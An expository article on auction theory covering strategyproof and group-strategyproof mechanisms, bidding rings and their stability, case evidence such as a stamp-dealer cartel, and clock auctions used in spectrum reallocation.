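# Group strategyproofness and integration-resistance in auctions

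## Truthful auctions and what they leave open to coalitions

An auction is a set of rules that turns bids into an allocation (who gets the goods) and payments (who pays what). Mechanism design is the study of how to find rules under which self-interested people will bring about a desired outcome. The usual obstacle is that only the bidders know what the goods are worth to them. Much of the field therefore concerns strategyproof auctions, in which no bidder acting alone can gain by misreporting a value.

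Group strategyproofness extends strategyproofness to coalitions, sets of participants who choose their actions jointly. It has stronger and weaker versions, depending on what a coalition can do. Integration-resistance is a related property for intermediaries who collect bids or orders from other people. It holds when no two intermediaries can raise their joint utility by having one give its bids to the other and hide them from everyone else. Both properties are hard to obtain, for reasons that appear even in the simplest strategyproof auction.

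### Values, utility, revenue and efficiency

A bidder's private value is the most that bidder would pay for the item. Other people do not know it, and it would not change if the bidder learned what they thought. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, used the example of a painting. Rivals may not know how much a bidder enjoys looking at it, or they may not know whether it is an old master or a copy. Only the enjoyment is a private value in the strict sense, because a bidder who learns that a rival thinks the painting is a copy may want to pay less. The basic theory of truthful bidding leaves out cases where a rival's opinion can change a bidder's value.

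A winner's utility is their value for the item minus their payment, so someone who values an item at 10 and pays 7 has utility 3. A loser who pays nothing has utility zero. Because utility is measured in money, a coalition's joint utility is the sum of its members' utilities, and members can divide this total among themselves through side payments made outside the auction.

Revenue is the total the seller collects. Efficiency is the total value of the goods to the people who receive them, and Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, subtract any cost of providing the goods. Prices don't count toward efficiency because they only move money from buyer to seller, so an auction can be perfectly efficient and earn the seller almost nothing.

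### The second-price auction

In the ordinary sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Bidding one's full value guarantees zero utility, so bidders bid less than their value, and how much less depends on their guesses about the others. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) shows that when N bidders draw their values uniformly from the range 0 to 1, each bids (N−1)/N of their value in equilibrium. With three bidders, someone with a value of 0.9 bids 0.6. When bidders' values are drawn from different distributions, the bidder with the highest value may lose.

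Vickrey proposed instead to give the item to the highest bidder for a price equal to the second-highest bid. To see why truthful bidding is then best, take a bidder with value v and let p be the highest bid among the others.

- If v is above p, a truthful bid wins and yields v − p. Any other bid above p yields exactly the same, because the bidder's own bid does not enter the price. A bid below p yields zero.
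- If v is below p, a truthful bid loses and yields zero. The only way to change that is to bid above p, and then the bidder pays more than the item is worth.

Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other bid whatever the others do, so the bidder does not need to know p. The seller does not lose on average by charging the second-highest bid instead of the highest, because people bid higher when they have no reason to bid below their values. In Vickrey's example, where values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, both auctions bring in an average of (N−1)/(N+1), which is 0.5 with three bidders. If the winner paid the third-highest bid, bidders would have a reason to bid above their values.

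The k-unit version sells k identical units to bidders who want one each. The k highest bidders win and all pay the (k+1)th highest bid, which Vickrey called the first rejected bid. If they paid the lowest accepted bid instead, the lowest winner would set the price and could gain by bidding below their value.

### The payment rule for one-number bidders

Both auctions follow a rule that covers every setting in which a bidder either wins or loses and a single private number gives the value of winning. Nisan proves the rule in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* for deterministic auctions in which losers pay nothing. Such an auction is strategyproof exactly when, with the other bids fixed, raising a winning bid never makes it lose, and each winner pays the critical value, the lowest bid that would still have won.

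In a truthful auction, winning must be monotone in the bid. If a low bid won and a higher bid lost, a bidder whose true value was the higher number would profit by bidding the lower one. All of a bidder's winning bids must also lead to the same price, or the bidder would choose the one with the lowest price. That price must equal the critical value. If it were higher, a bidder with a value between the two would win at a loss and would do better to bid less. If it were lower, a bidder with a value between the two would lose an item worth more to them than its price and would do better to bid more.

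When the seller uses randomness, the probability of winning takes the place of winning. Write x(b) for the chance that bid b wins, again with the other bids fixed. The chance must never fall as b rises, and the expected payment has to be

$$p(b) = b\,x(b) - \int_0^b x(z)\,dz.$$

Suppose a bidder has no chance of winning with a bid below 4, an even chance between 4 and 10, and is certain to win above 10. A bidder who bids 12 then pays 12 − (3 + 2) = 7 on average. This is the average of 4, the price for the first half of the probability of winning, and 10, the price for the second half, so each slice of probability has its own critical value. Myerson derived the corresponding result for bidders who know only the distribution of their rivals' values and maximise expected gain.

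This rule seriously limits what a designer can do about collusion, because the choice of who wins also determines the payments. If a seller wants the item to go to the person with the highest value and charges losers nothing, the only strategyproof price is the second-highest bid.

### The VCG mechanism and posted prices

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves or VCG mechanism carries the second-price idea over to outcomes of any kind, including auctions of different goods in packages. Each bidder i reports a value $v_i(a)$ for every possible outcome a. The auctioneer picks the outcome a* with the highest total reported value and charges bidder i

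$$p_i = \max_b \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*).$$

The left-hand term is the highest total value the others could have obtained without bidder i, and the right-hand term is the total value they actually obtain. The difference is the loss that bidder i causes them. The bidder's own value minus this payment equals the total value of a* to everybody, less a quantity the bidder cannot influence. The bidder therefore wants the total value to everybody to be as large as possible, and a truthful report makes the auctioneer maximise it.

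With one item, the formula gives the second price. For several identical units, Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give the example of a bidder who wins two units when the rivals' highest rejected bids are 12 and 11, and who pays 23. They also prove that, under mild conditions on the possible values, VCG is the only mechanism in which truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, the outcome is always efficient, and losers neither pay nor receive anything.

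A posted price is a take-it-or-leave-it price that does not depend on anyone's bid. It is strategyproof because a buyer can only accept or refuse, and it is safe from bribery because nothing one buyer says can change another buyer's price. But the seller has to guess what price to set. Suppose three bidders value a single item at 10, 7 and 4. A price of 8 sells it to the bidder who values it most, for more than the 7 a second-price auction would bring. A price of 12 sells nothing. At a price of 3 all three want the item, and if the seller draws lots, the bidder who values it at 4 may get it.

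### The gap: 10, 7 and 4

Suppose the same three bidders, A (value 10), B (value 7) and C (value 4), compete for the item in a second-price auction. If all bid truthfully, A wins, pays 7 and has utility 3, while B and C have zero. If B instead bids 0, A still wins but pays 4, so A's utility rises to 6 while B's stays at zero.

| | Price | A's utility | B's utility | Joint utility of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
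| All bid truthfully | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B bids 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The pair gains 3, all of it from the seller. Efficiency does not change, since A gets the item either way. If A makes B a side payment of 1, both are strictly better off than under truthful bidding.

This is consistent with the proof above. Neither bidder can gain by misreporting alone, but B's bid sets A's price. In a strategyproof auction, a winner's own bid doesn't affect the price they pay, so when the price depends on competing bids, other bidders control it. B also has no reason to break the deal during the auction, since a bid of 7 would still lose, and beating A would mean paying 10 for something worth 7 to B.

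Bribing a single losing bidder helps only if that bidder sets the price. With one unit for sale, B sets the price, so nothing changes if C alone bids 0. If B and C both bid 0, A gets the item for nothing and the three together gain 7. With two units for sale, C sets the price for both winners. A and B each pay 4 when C is truthful and nothing when C bids 0, so C's bid of 0 saves them 8 in total.

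Vickrey knew that bidders might collude, but his argument for truthful bidding assumed they did not, with the words "collusion aside". Graham and Marshall (1987) observed that nearly all theoretical work still assumed bidders acted on their own, although allegations of collusion at auctions were widespread. Ascending auctions have the same weakness as sealed-bid ones. The bidding stops at about the second-highest value, so B can help A by dropping out early, and Klemperer (2002) judged ascending and uniform-price auctions "very vulnerable to collusion". How bidding rings (bidders who agree to suppress competition among themselves) pick their winner and share the proceeds is a separate subject.

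In VCG mechanisms generally, collusion can be a worse problem, because the colluders may not need side payments. Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, consider three people deciding on a public project that costs nothing to build and is worth −3, +1 and +1 to them. Honest reports sum to −1 and the project fails. If the two supporters each report +3, the sum is +3 and the project goes ahead. Neither supporter pays anything, because the other two reports sum to zero, which is enough for approval. Each supporter therefore gains 1 without any side payment.

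They also proved that guarding only against coalitions of certain sizes does not solve the problem. If a mechanism for such projects always makes the efficient decision and makes truth-telling a dominant strategy for individuals, then for any size of two or more, some coalition of that size can raise its total utility by lying. A planner who knew who was colluding could treat each coalition as one participant and run the mechanism as usual, but planners do not normally know this.

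### What a coalition is able to do

Whether the deal between A and B counts as a failure of the auction depends on the test used and on whether they can pay each other. Without side payments, A gains and B neither gains nor loses. The auction therefore passes a test that forbids only deals in which every member strictly gains, but fails one that also forbids deals in which some members gain and none lose. If members can pay one another, the two tests are equivalent and only the members' joint utility matters.

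A coalition that can also trade the goods afterwards can defeat even posted prices. Suppose a seller with plenty of units posts a price of 9 to A, who values a unit at 10, and a price of 5 to C. Acting alone, A buys and gets a utility of 1, while C refuses. If C instead buys at 5 and passes the unit to A, their combined utility is 5. Goldberg and Hartline note that preventing this as well requires the seller to post the same price to everyone.

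A coalition also depends on what its members know. A has to find out that B is the one to pay, and C could falsely claim to value the item at 7 and charge A for a silence that is worth nothing. Green and Laffont deliberately set such difficulties aside by assuming that a coalition can make its members carry out the plan, which is the pessimistic case for the designer. A coalition that doesn't know what outsiders will report also risks a loss. If the opponent in their example reports −5 instead of −3, the two supporters still push the project through, but each owes 2 for something worth 1.

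Coalitions can also change how many bidders they appear to be. If A and B merge into one firm before the single-item auction, the firm bids 10 and pays 4 without lying. Vickrey wrote that combining two buyers into one in a multi-unit auction brings in "built-in collusion". If A and C merge when two units are for sale at a uniform first-rejected price, the merged buyer's own second bid of 4 sets the price of its first unit, so it gains by lowering that bid to 0. VCG payments remove the reason to lie because they depend only on rivals' bids, but the merged buyer now pays 0 where A used to pay 4. Bidding under several names cannot help a bidder in a single-item second-price auction, where extra bids can only raise the price, but it can help in package auctions, as Ausubel and Milgrom show.

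Finally, a coalition may include people other than the bidders. An agency that bids for both A and B can leave out B's bid. Vickrey also worried about the seller's side. An agent running the sale could cheat the seller by showing A's bid to B, paying B to keep quiet and letting A have the item at the third bid. Or the seller could see A's bid of 10, slip in a fake bid of 9.99 and collect that instead of 7. To prevent fake bids, he suggested that a trustworthy third party receive all the bids and deliver them to the seller at the same moment. He had no comparable remedy for the bribe, and he conceded that if nobody could prevent such corruption, it would count seriously against the second-price method.

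## Bidding rings in single-item auctions

If A, B and C value an item at 10, 7 and 4 in a second-price auction, A and B can profit by agreeing that B will bid 0, so that A pays 4 instead of 7. *Auctions and Bid Rigging* (Hendricks, McAfee and Williams, 2014) notes that such agreements are illegal in the United States, the European Union, China and many other places. Because no court will enforce them, a ring lasts only if its members do better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it, which depends on how the auction sets its price.

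### Whether the partner can cheat

In a second-price auction, B has no reason to cheat as long as A bids 10. In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so the ring gains only if A bids low. C will not bid above 4, so A bids just above that, say 4.01. B can then bid 4.5, win the item and gain 2.5. A could prevent this by bidding 7, but A would have to bid 7 without a ring too, so the ring would gain nothing. *Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Robinson, 1985) concludes that rings are stable at ascending auctions and unstable at sealed first-price auctions, and suggests that this may be why sellers so often choose sealed auctions.

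A could also pay B to stay out of the first-price auction. B can earn almost 3 by outbidding A's 4.01, so B will want about 3, which leaves A with 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. If A bids 5 instead, B can earn only 2 by outbidding, so A pays B 1 less but pays 1 more in the auction. For any bid between 4 and 7, A ends up with about 3, the same as by competing, and B takes the whole gain. A therefore has little reason to organise the ring.

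The case for the ring's stability at ascending auctions is weaker than it looks, because B risks nothing by staying in the bidding up to 7 in case A drops out early, and if B does this the ring gains nothing. *Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions* (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren, 2019) reports an experiment with 144 students in groups of three, where everyone knew what the item was worth to each member of their group. A non-binding agreement named the student with the highest value as the only one who should bid. Half the students played first-price auctions and half played ascending ones, for at least 35 rounds and with new groups each round.

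The agreement held more often in the ascending auctions, which were also more efficient but brought in less revenue. These results also held when the groups stayed together. Three earlier experiments had found no such advantage for rings at ascending or second-price auctions. But in two of those, the rules prevented bidders from breaking the agreement, and two used sealed second-price auctions instead of ascending ones.

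### How a ring picks its winner and divides the gain

So far A and B have known each other's values. A real ring has to find out which member should win, and it can't just ask, because members who expect a cheap item or a payment have a reason to exaggerate their values. Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, solved this problem with a pre-auction knockout, a private auction held before the real one.

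1. The ring appoints an outsider as its centre, to act as mediator and banker. The centre pays every member the same fixed sum in advance.
2. Each member sends the centre a sealed report of their value.
3. The centre advises the member with the highest report to bid that amount in the real auction, and advises the others to bid nothing.
4. If the chosen member wins for less than the ring's second-highest report, they pay the centre the difference.

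If A and B form a ring and report 10 and 7, A wins the item from the seller for 4 and then pays the centre 3. A pays 7 in total, as in an honest auction, so members have the same reason to report truthfully as bidders in any second-price auction. The fixed sum does not depend on anyone's report, so it does not affect this incentive.

The centre sets the fixed sum so that it breaks even on average. If all three bidders' values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 12, a ring of two saves an average of 1 per auction, so each member gets 0.50. In the example, A ends up with 3.50 and B with 0.50, and the centre keeps 2. In the two auctions out of three where the ring does not contain both top bidders, the centre collects nothing and loses 1. If C joins too, the ring has no competition, its average saving rises to 6, and each member gets 2. Graham and Marshall proved that for a given reserve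 price (the lowest price the seller will accept) a member's expected gain always rises with the size of the ring, so the best ring includes everybody.

Since the knockout works like a second-price auction, rings can form inside it. If A, B and C are all members, A and B can agree that B will report 0. A then pays the centre 4 instead of 7. Graham and Marshall acknowledged that their scheme does not prevent this, and the ring members and auctioneers they interviewed described such rings within rings.

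*A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker, 2010) describes a bidding ring from 1919, when such rings were still legal in Britain. At the sale of the Ruxley Lodge library, 81 London booksellers formed a ring and bought books for £3,161. They then re-auctioned the books among themselves in four rounds, with 81, 24, 15 and finally 8 participants, and raised another £10,292. The participants in each round shared its proceeds equally, so those who stayed in longest received the most.

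Many rings are much less formal. Graham and Marshall mention strangers at a local estate sale who find out while talking that they want the same things and agree not to bid against each other. A retired auctioneer told Graham and Marshall that in 40 years he had never attended an auction without a ring.

### Strong and weak cartels

*Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) studies first-price auctions and distinguishes strong cartels, whose members can pay one another, from weak cartels, whose members cannot. Hendricks and colleagues describe how a strong cartel that includes every bidder can work. The members first hold a first-price knockout auction among themselves. The winner then bids the reserve price in the real auction and divides the difference between the winning knockout bid and the reserve price equally among the losers.

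With three bidders, values distributed uniformly from 0 upwards and no reserve price, each member bids half their value in the knockout in equilibrium. A, whose value is 10, therefore bids 5, gets the item for almost nothing and pays B and C 2.50 each. A's profit is 5, compared with 3.33 in an ordinary first-price auction, where A would bid two-thirds of 10. The item still goes to the person who values it most.

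The scheme assumes that the ring can control what its members bid. If it cannot, B can enter the real auction and beat A's near-zero bid. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, showed that a ring without this control can end all competition among its members at second-price auctions but not at first-price auctions.

A cartel member who claims a high value can have a better chance of winning only if they also expect to pay more, because otherwise every member would claim a high value. In a strong cartel the extra money goes to the other members, but in a weak cartel, whose members cannot pay each other, it can only go to the seller, which reduces the cartel's gain. McAfee and McMillan found that a weak cartel can do no better than have its members submit identical bids. Every member who values the item above the reserve price bids exactly that price, and the seller picks a winner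 at random.

With a reserve price of 1, A, B and C each have a one-in-three chance of winning. Their expected utilities are 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 6, whereas a strong cartel would have made 9. A would also get a utility of 3 in an honest second-price auction, so A gains nothing by colluding. The seller receives 1 instead of 7, and the item often goes to a bidder who doesn't value it most. Identical bids also look suspicious, and they became much less common after the US Federal Trade Commission prosecuted many cases of identical bidding in the mid-twentieth century.

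Rings that meet at one auction after another can take turns winning, and they can use future auctions as a substitute for money. Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn (2004), reviewed by Hendricks and colleagues, studied bidders who cannot talk to or pay one another and learn only who won. These bidders do better than by taking turns if past winners have a lower chance of winning later, but they still earn much less than a perfect ring. In Athey and Bagwell (2001), two firms can discuss their costs before each auction, and promises of later contracts can replace side payments entirely if the firms care enough about future profits.

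### Which auction formats are easier to rig

Robinson compared ascending and first-price auctions. Economists usually treated ascending and second-price auctions as equally easy to rig, and Graham and Marshall found that the two formats bring in the same revenue when a ring is present. Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* (2009), found that the two formats can differ in how easy they are to rig, depending on whom the ring can charge and what the bidders can see.

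If a ring can make its members pay whether or not they win, it can collude in any second-price or ascending auction, whatever the auction's other details. The member who reports the highest value to the ring buys the right to be its only bidder. In many prosecuted rings, though, only a member who won the item paid anything, so the ring had to know who won.

Suppose the seller lets people register under several names and does not publish them. A can report the highest possible value to the ring, so that B stays out, and then bid under a name the ring does not know. The other members believe that an outsider won and that A owes nothing. B could do the same when B's value is above C's. If every member can avoid paying, the ring cannot remove all competition among its members.

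A ring can counter this trick at an ascending auction that displays the registered name behind each bid. Its members claim their names beforehand, and each member keeps bidding up to their own value as long as an unclaimed name is still in the auction. If A uses a secret name, B bids up to 7 and A saves nothing.

The table covers rings that can charge only winners, in auctions where the seller announces the name on the winning bid. "Yes" means the ring can end all competition among its members.

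| Format | Names and owners public | Names public, owners hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending, names shown during bidding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ascending, names not shown | Yes | Usually no | No |
| Second-price | Yes | Usually no | No |

The exceptions in the middle column are rings that include every bidder and auctions where all the outsiders credibly claim their names, because in both cases any unclaimed name reveals cheating.

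A ring's winner sometimes refuses to share the gains. In March 1985 three companies agreed to rig a US government timber auction known as the "Up and Adam" sale. Astoria Plywood was to win and share the logs with the others. It won, but the companies never divided the logs, and the head of one of the other two became the government's main witness.

### Merging instead of colluding

Two bidders who merge openly don't need a secret agreement. If the merged firm can use the item wherever it is worth most, its value is the larger of the two original values. A merger of A and B is worth 10, the same as their ring. An agency that bids once on behalf of two buyers can have the same effect on the price.

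In a second-price auction, a merger of two firms lowers the price only when they have the two highest values. With three bidders and values spread uniformly between 0 and 12, the merger lowers the average price from 6 to 5, the same loss a two-member ring causes. With ten bidders, the average loss is only about 0.02, because the merging firms are rarely the top two.

In a first-price auction, a merger removes the partner who might cheat, which a ring cannot easily do. The merged firm can bid just above 4 without worrying about B. Janssen and Karamychev, in *Mergers in Bidding Markets* (abstract posted by Sokol), found that bidders shade their bids more after such a merger and that the seller's revenue falls. They also considered firms whose value has two parts, where the merged firm takes the better of each. If A's 10 is made up of 6 and 4, and B's 7 is made up of 2 and 5, the merged firm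 values the item at 6 + 5 = 11. In this model the other firms do not shade their bids more, and revenue rises. All bidders have an incentive to merge in both models, so the seller cannot infer from two firms' wish to merge whether the merger will raise or lower prices.

### Evidence from real rings

The most detailed evidence comes from a ring of 11 wholesale stamp dealers that operated mainly in New York for 15 to 20 years until 1997. Asker obtained the ring's records from the New York Attorney General's office. They cover one year, 11 sales and more than 1,700 lots, and include every member's knockout bid and the payments between members. Before each sale, the dealers sent sealed bids to a New York taxi driver, who determined the winner of each lot and usually bid for that dealer in the real auction, up to the winning knockout bid.

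The ring paid its losing members according to how much they had bid. For one lot at Sotheby's in June 1997, which the ring bought for $6,750, the payments were as follows.

| Knockout bid | Payment |
|---|---|
| $9,000 | pays $625 |
| $8,000 | receives $437.50 |
| $7,500 | receives $187.50 |
| $5,100 | nothing |

The dealer who bid $9,000 kept half of every gap between bids and gave the rest to the losers who had bid at least the higher bid in that gap. Half of the gap between $6,750 and $7,500 was $375, which two losers shared equally. Half of the gap between $7,500 and $8,000 was $250, which went to the dealer who bid $8,000.

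These rules give members a reason to bid above their values, because a higher losing bid earns a larger payment. Asker estimated that a dealer who valued a lot at $800 would bid about $877 in the knockout. Since the winning knockout bid was also the ring's limit in the real auction, the ring sometimes bought stamps for more than they were worth to any member. Graham and Marshall's equal, fixed payments would have avoided this, but they would have paid too much to the dealers who were much weaker bidders than others.

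Asker estimated the ring's effects from the lots on which two members had bid. Treating knockout bids as true values gives an average loss to the seller of $74 on each lot the ring won. Correcting for the exaggeration in those bids reduces this to between $27 and $37. The estimate is a range because the records do not show how many outsiders were bidding. The ring lowered the price in 27% of the lots it won, by an average of 17%. It may have raised the price in as many as 19% of them.

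The ring also hurt outside bidders, since its inflated limits sometimes led it to outbid them or made them pay more. Asker concluded that they probably lost at least as much as the sellers did. An ideal ring at an ascending auction does not affect outsiders. The loss of efficiency was less than 1% of the value of the stamps. The ring earned about $26 per lot won, or 72% of what a perfectly run ring would have made.

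Procurement auctions, in which the lowest bidder wins a contract, show that rings can survive under first-price rules when the same firms meet repeatedly. Hendricks and colleagues describe a study by Porter and Zona (1993) of 186 highway contracts on Long Island, worth about $120 million, between 1979 and 1985. For each job, the state published a list of the firms that had bought the plans, and afterwards announced every bid and bidder. A ring could therefore see whom it had to include and whether anyone had cheated.

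Porter and Zona compared five firms suspected of collusion with their competitors on 75 paving jobs. Among the competitors, the same factors, such as spare capacity, explained both who bid lowest and how the losing bids ranked. Among the five suspects, the losing bids followed a different pattern from the lowest bids, as one would expect if the losing bids were fakes meant to look like competition. A federal court had convicted one of the five firms of bid rigging in 1984, and prosecutors had named the other four as co-conspirators.

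Rings at first-price auctions also change what outsiders charge. An outsider who expects weak competition can bid less aggressively, and the buyer then overpays even when the ring loses. Economists call this overpayment umbrella damages. Cornerstone Research's *Bid Rigging and Umbrella Damages* (2023) cites an estimate from Caoui's (2022) study of a ring in Texas milk auctions, which put umbrella damages at 35% to 100% of the damages the ring caused directly. An investigator who counted only the contracts the ring won could therefore miss up to half of the total damages.

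### What a seller can do

The simplest defence is a reserve price. If the ring includes every bidder, the seller faces a single buyer, and the reserve price becomes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. With three bidders and values spread uniformly between 0 and 12, the best reserve price is 6 against honest bidders and about 7.56 against a ring of all three. At 7.56, the seller earns 5.67 on average from the ring, but the item goes unsold in one auction out of four. The seller would earn 6.38 on average from honest bidders with a reserve price of 6, and almost nothing from a ring with no reserve price.

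A reserve price this high can leave the bidders worse off than if they had never colluded. In the same example, they earn 1.91 in total, compared with 2.06 if they compete under the lower reserve price. Graham and Marshall found that this happens when values are uniformly distributed and there are fewer than five bidders. The ring still forms because, once the seller has set the reserve price, the bidders do better by colluding.

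The seller also has to know that there is a ring, and rings try to hide. At an ascending auction with only one serious bidder, the bidding stops early, which makes the auctioneer suspicious. Some auctioneers respond by inventing higher bids. Ring members therefore bid against one another for show. In Graham and Marshall's model, they can do this so well that the auctioneer learns nothing useful about the ring from the last bid. The auctioneer's best response is a fixed reserve price based on the ring's likely size.

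The second defence is to publish less. Marshall and Marx recommend hiding who has registered and who is bidding, and publishing the results only after the sale, so that outsiders can still check them. This would work best against rings that form for a single sale, because firms that meet in many markets have other ways to punish one another. Hiding bids also makes it easier for a dishonest auctioneer to cheat, though Marshall and Marx argue that running the auction by computer reduces this risk.

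Keeping identities secret is also difficult. The rules of the US Federal Communications Commission's first spectrum auction were meant to hide which company was behind which name, but bidders worked it out by watching who entered and left the bidding booths when new bids appeared. Hiding identities can also help a ring. Russian oil and gas lease auctions required at least two registered bidders, and many of those with exactly two ended after a single bid. Marshall and Marx infer that one company had often registered twice or had arranged for someone else to register.

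Sellers can also change the payment rule. Klemperer considered what he called an Anglo-Dutch auction, which adds a final sealed-bid stage to an ascending auction. The price rises until two bidders remain, then each makes a sealed offer and the winner pays what they offered. If A and B reach the final stage at a price of 4, B can again offer 4.5. Other designs rely on ring members not knowing one another's values.

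First-price rules also make it harder for a ring to recruit. *Auctions and Bid Rigging* explains that an outsider at an ascending auction gains nothing from the ring, whereas an outsider at a first-price auction may win more often and more cheaply because of it. *Optimal Ring Size at First-Price Auctions* (2015) shows that the best ring at a first-price auction therefore usually leaves out some bidders, especially when there are many. Some competition then remains, but because the ring and the outsiders shade their bids by different amounts, the item may not go to the bidder who values it most.

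## Group strategyproofness without side payments

When the members of a ring cannot pay one another, each gets only their own outcome from the auction. Group strategyproofness guarantees that such a coalition cannot gain by misreporting. It has two versions, which differ in whether a coalition counts as gaining when some members benefit and the others neither gain nor lose.

An auction is weakly group strategyproof if no coalition can misreport so that every member is strictly better off. It is strongly group strategyproof if no coalition can misreport so that some member gains and none loses. In symbols, let $v_C$ be the true values of the members of coalition C, $b_C$ their false bids and $b_{-C}$ the bids of everyone else. The coalition breaks the weak guarantee if

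$$u_i(b_C, b_{-C}) > u_i(v_C, b_{-C}) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } C.$$

A coalition breaks the strong guarantee if a joint misreport leaves every member at least as well off as truthful bidding would, and at least one member strictly better off. Both the weak and strong guarantees must hold for every coalition, all true values and any bids by outsiders.

Strong group strategyproofness implies weak group strategyproofness, because a lie that makes every member of a coalition better off also makes some member better off and none worse off. Weak group strategyproofness implies strategyproofness, because a coalition may have only one member. "Weak" and "strong" describe the guarantee here and are unrelated to the earlier distinction between weak and strong cartels, since both guarantees concern coalitions without side payments.

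Many authors write "group strategyproof" without saying which version they mean. Goldberg and Hartline mean the strong one, while Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017), in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*, mean the weak one. *Strong Observable Substitutability and the Cumulative Offer Mechanism* (2026), a paper on matching markets, notes that both definitions are standard and adopts the weaker. The two versions are equivalent when nobody is indifferent between two outcomes, as in many models of voting. They differ in auctions, because a losing bidder who pays nothing is indifferent between all the outcomes in which they lose.

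### What a losing bidder can do for free

In the second-price auction with values of 10, 7 and 4, B's bid of 0 lowers A's price from 7 to 4 and leaves B's payoff unchanged, so the auction is not strongly group strategyproof.

The single-item second-price auction is weakly group strategyproof. Only one bidder can win, and any coalition member who loses gets a utility of zero, which is no better than what truthful bidding gave them. A coalition whose members all gain could therefore contain only the winner, and a single bidder cannot gain by lying because the auction is strategyproof.

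With k units for sale, a coalition can include several winners, but the guarantee still holds if each bidder wants only one unit. Let p be the price under truthful bidding, which is the (k+1)th highest value. All the members can gain only if they all win at a price below p. At least k+1 bidders value a unit at p or more, and only k can win, so at least one of them must lose. If that loser is outside the coalition, they still bid p or more, so the price has not fallen. If the loser is a member, their payoff is zero, so they have not gained.

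Losing bidders can change someone else's result without changing their own, which no strongly group strategyproof mechanism can allow. If one bidder has two possible reports that give them the same result but give a second bidder different utilities, the first can switch to the report that is better for the second, who then gains while the first is no worse off. *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* (2026) proves that a rule for allocating houses without money is strongly group strategyproof exactly when it is strategyproof and nobody can change another person's welfare while leaving their own unchanged. When money is involved, Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, points to mechanisms that groups can still manipulate even though they are strategyproof and satisfy a closely related condition called non-bossiness.

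### Clock auctions

VCG mechanisms do not, in general, meet even the weak guarantee. The two supporters of a public project in Green and Laffont's example both gained by exaggerating, and the same thing can happen to a buyer in an auction. In *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, Milgrom and Segal (2020) give a case based on the US Federal Communications Commission's "incentive auction", on which they advised. To free part of the television band for wireless broadband, the Commission paid some stations about $10.1 billion to give up their broadcasting rights and had to fit the rest into fewer channels without interference.

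In their example, there are three stations and one channel left. Station 2 lies between the others and interferes with both, while stations 1 and 3 are far enough apart to share the channel. The buyer must therefore buy out either station 2 or both of its neighbours. Suppose broadcasting is worth 2 to station 1, 10 to station 2 and 3 to station 3. Buying out stations 1 and 3 is efficient, because it loses a value of 5 instead of 10. VCG pays each of them the most it could have asked for and still sold, which is 10 − 3 = 7 for station 1 and 10 − 2 = 8 for station 3.

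Each station's price is lowered only by the other's report, so if both report 0, VCG pays them 10 each. Station 1 gains 3 and station 3 gains 2, with no side payment. Neither has a reason to back out, because a station's own report does not affect what it receives as long as it sells.

The Commission used a descending clock auction instead. The auctioneer starts with high offers and lowers some of them in each round. A station whose offer has fallen may either accept the lower offer for now or leave for good, and leaving means it keeps broadcasting. When the offers stop falling, the stations that are still in sell at their last accepted price. An offer never goes back up. (An ascending clock auction is the mirror image, for selling.)

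The buyer always offers station 2 twice what it offers each of the others, because station 2 interferes with twice as many stations. When the offers reach 10 for station 2 and 5 for the others, station 2 leaves the auction. Neither of its neighbours can then go back on air, so their offers freeze and the buyer pays them 5 each. Stations 1 and 3 cannot do better by colluding, because station 2's exit fixed the price.

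A station plays truthfully if it stays in while the offer is above its value and leaves once it is not. Milgrom and Segal prove that this strategy is obviously dominant in the sense of Li (2017). A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a player might depart from it, the best possible outcome of departing is no better than the worst possible outcome of sticking to it. If station 2 is offered 8, any sale that follows from staying in will be at 8 or less, which is a loss. If it is offered 12, leaving gives it a gain of zero, and staying cannot give it less, because it can always leave later. The station doesn't need to understand how the auctioneer sets the offers, or trust the auctioneer to follow the announced rule.

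A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if truthful play is an obviously dominant strategy, and every such mechanism is weakly group strategyproof. When a coalition carries out a plan to deviate, the first member to depart from truthful play does so at a point they would have reached anyway, because everyone has acted truthfully until then. From that point, the best result of departing is no better than the worst result of staying truthful, so this member does not strictly gain.

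An auction can be weakly group strategyproof without being obviously strategyproof. The sealed second-price auction is an example. It is not obviously strategyproof because a bidder who bids above their value might win at a low price, while a truthful bidder might get nothing. This may explain why people often bid untruthfully in sealed second-price auctions and truthfully in ascending ones, a laboratory finding by Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987) that Milgrom and Segal cite.

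Clock auctions are not strongly group strategyproof, for the same reason that the second-price auction is not. If station 2 leaves when its offer is 20, stations 1 and 3 receive 10 each instead of 5, and station 2 keeps broadcasting, as it would have anyway.

They can also choose the wrong stations. Suppose the values are 1, 8 and 5. Station 3 leaves when its offer reaches 5, and the buyer then has to buy out station 2 for 10. This destroys a value of 8, while buying out stations 1 and 3 would have destroyed only 6. Milgrom and Segal point out that no choice of weights prevents such mistakes for all values. But in five simulations on a smaller version of the Commission's problem, the value lost was on average only about 5% above the minimum, and the buyer paid on average 24% less than under VCG. The full problem was also too large for VCG. With 2,000 stations, a 1% error in one of the two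 totals in the VCG formula would change a station's payment by 20 times the value of an average station.

### When protection against individuals is enough

In some settings, every strategyproof mechanism is also weakly group strategyproof. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010), in *Individual versus group strategy-proofness*, looked for what these settings have in common.

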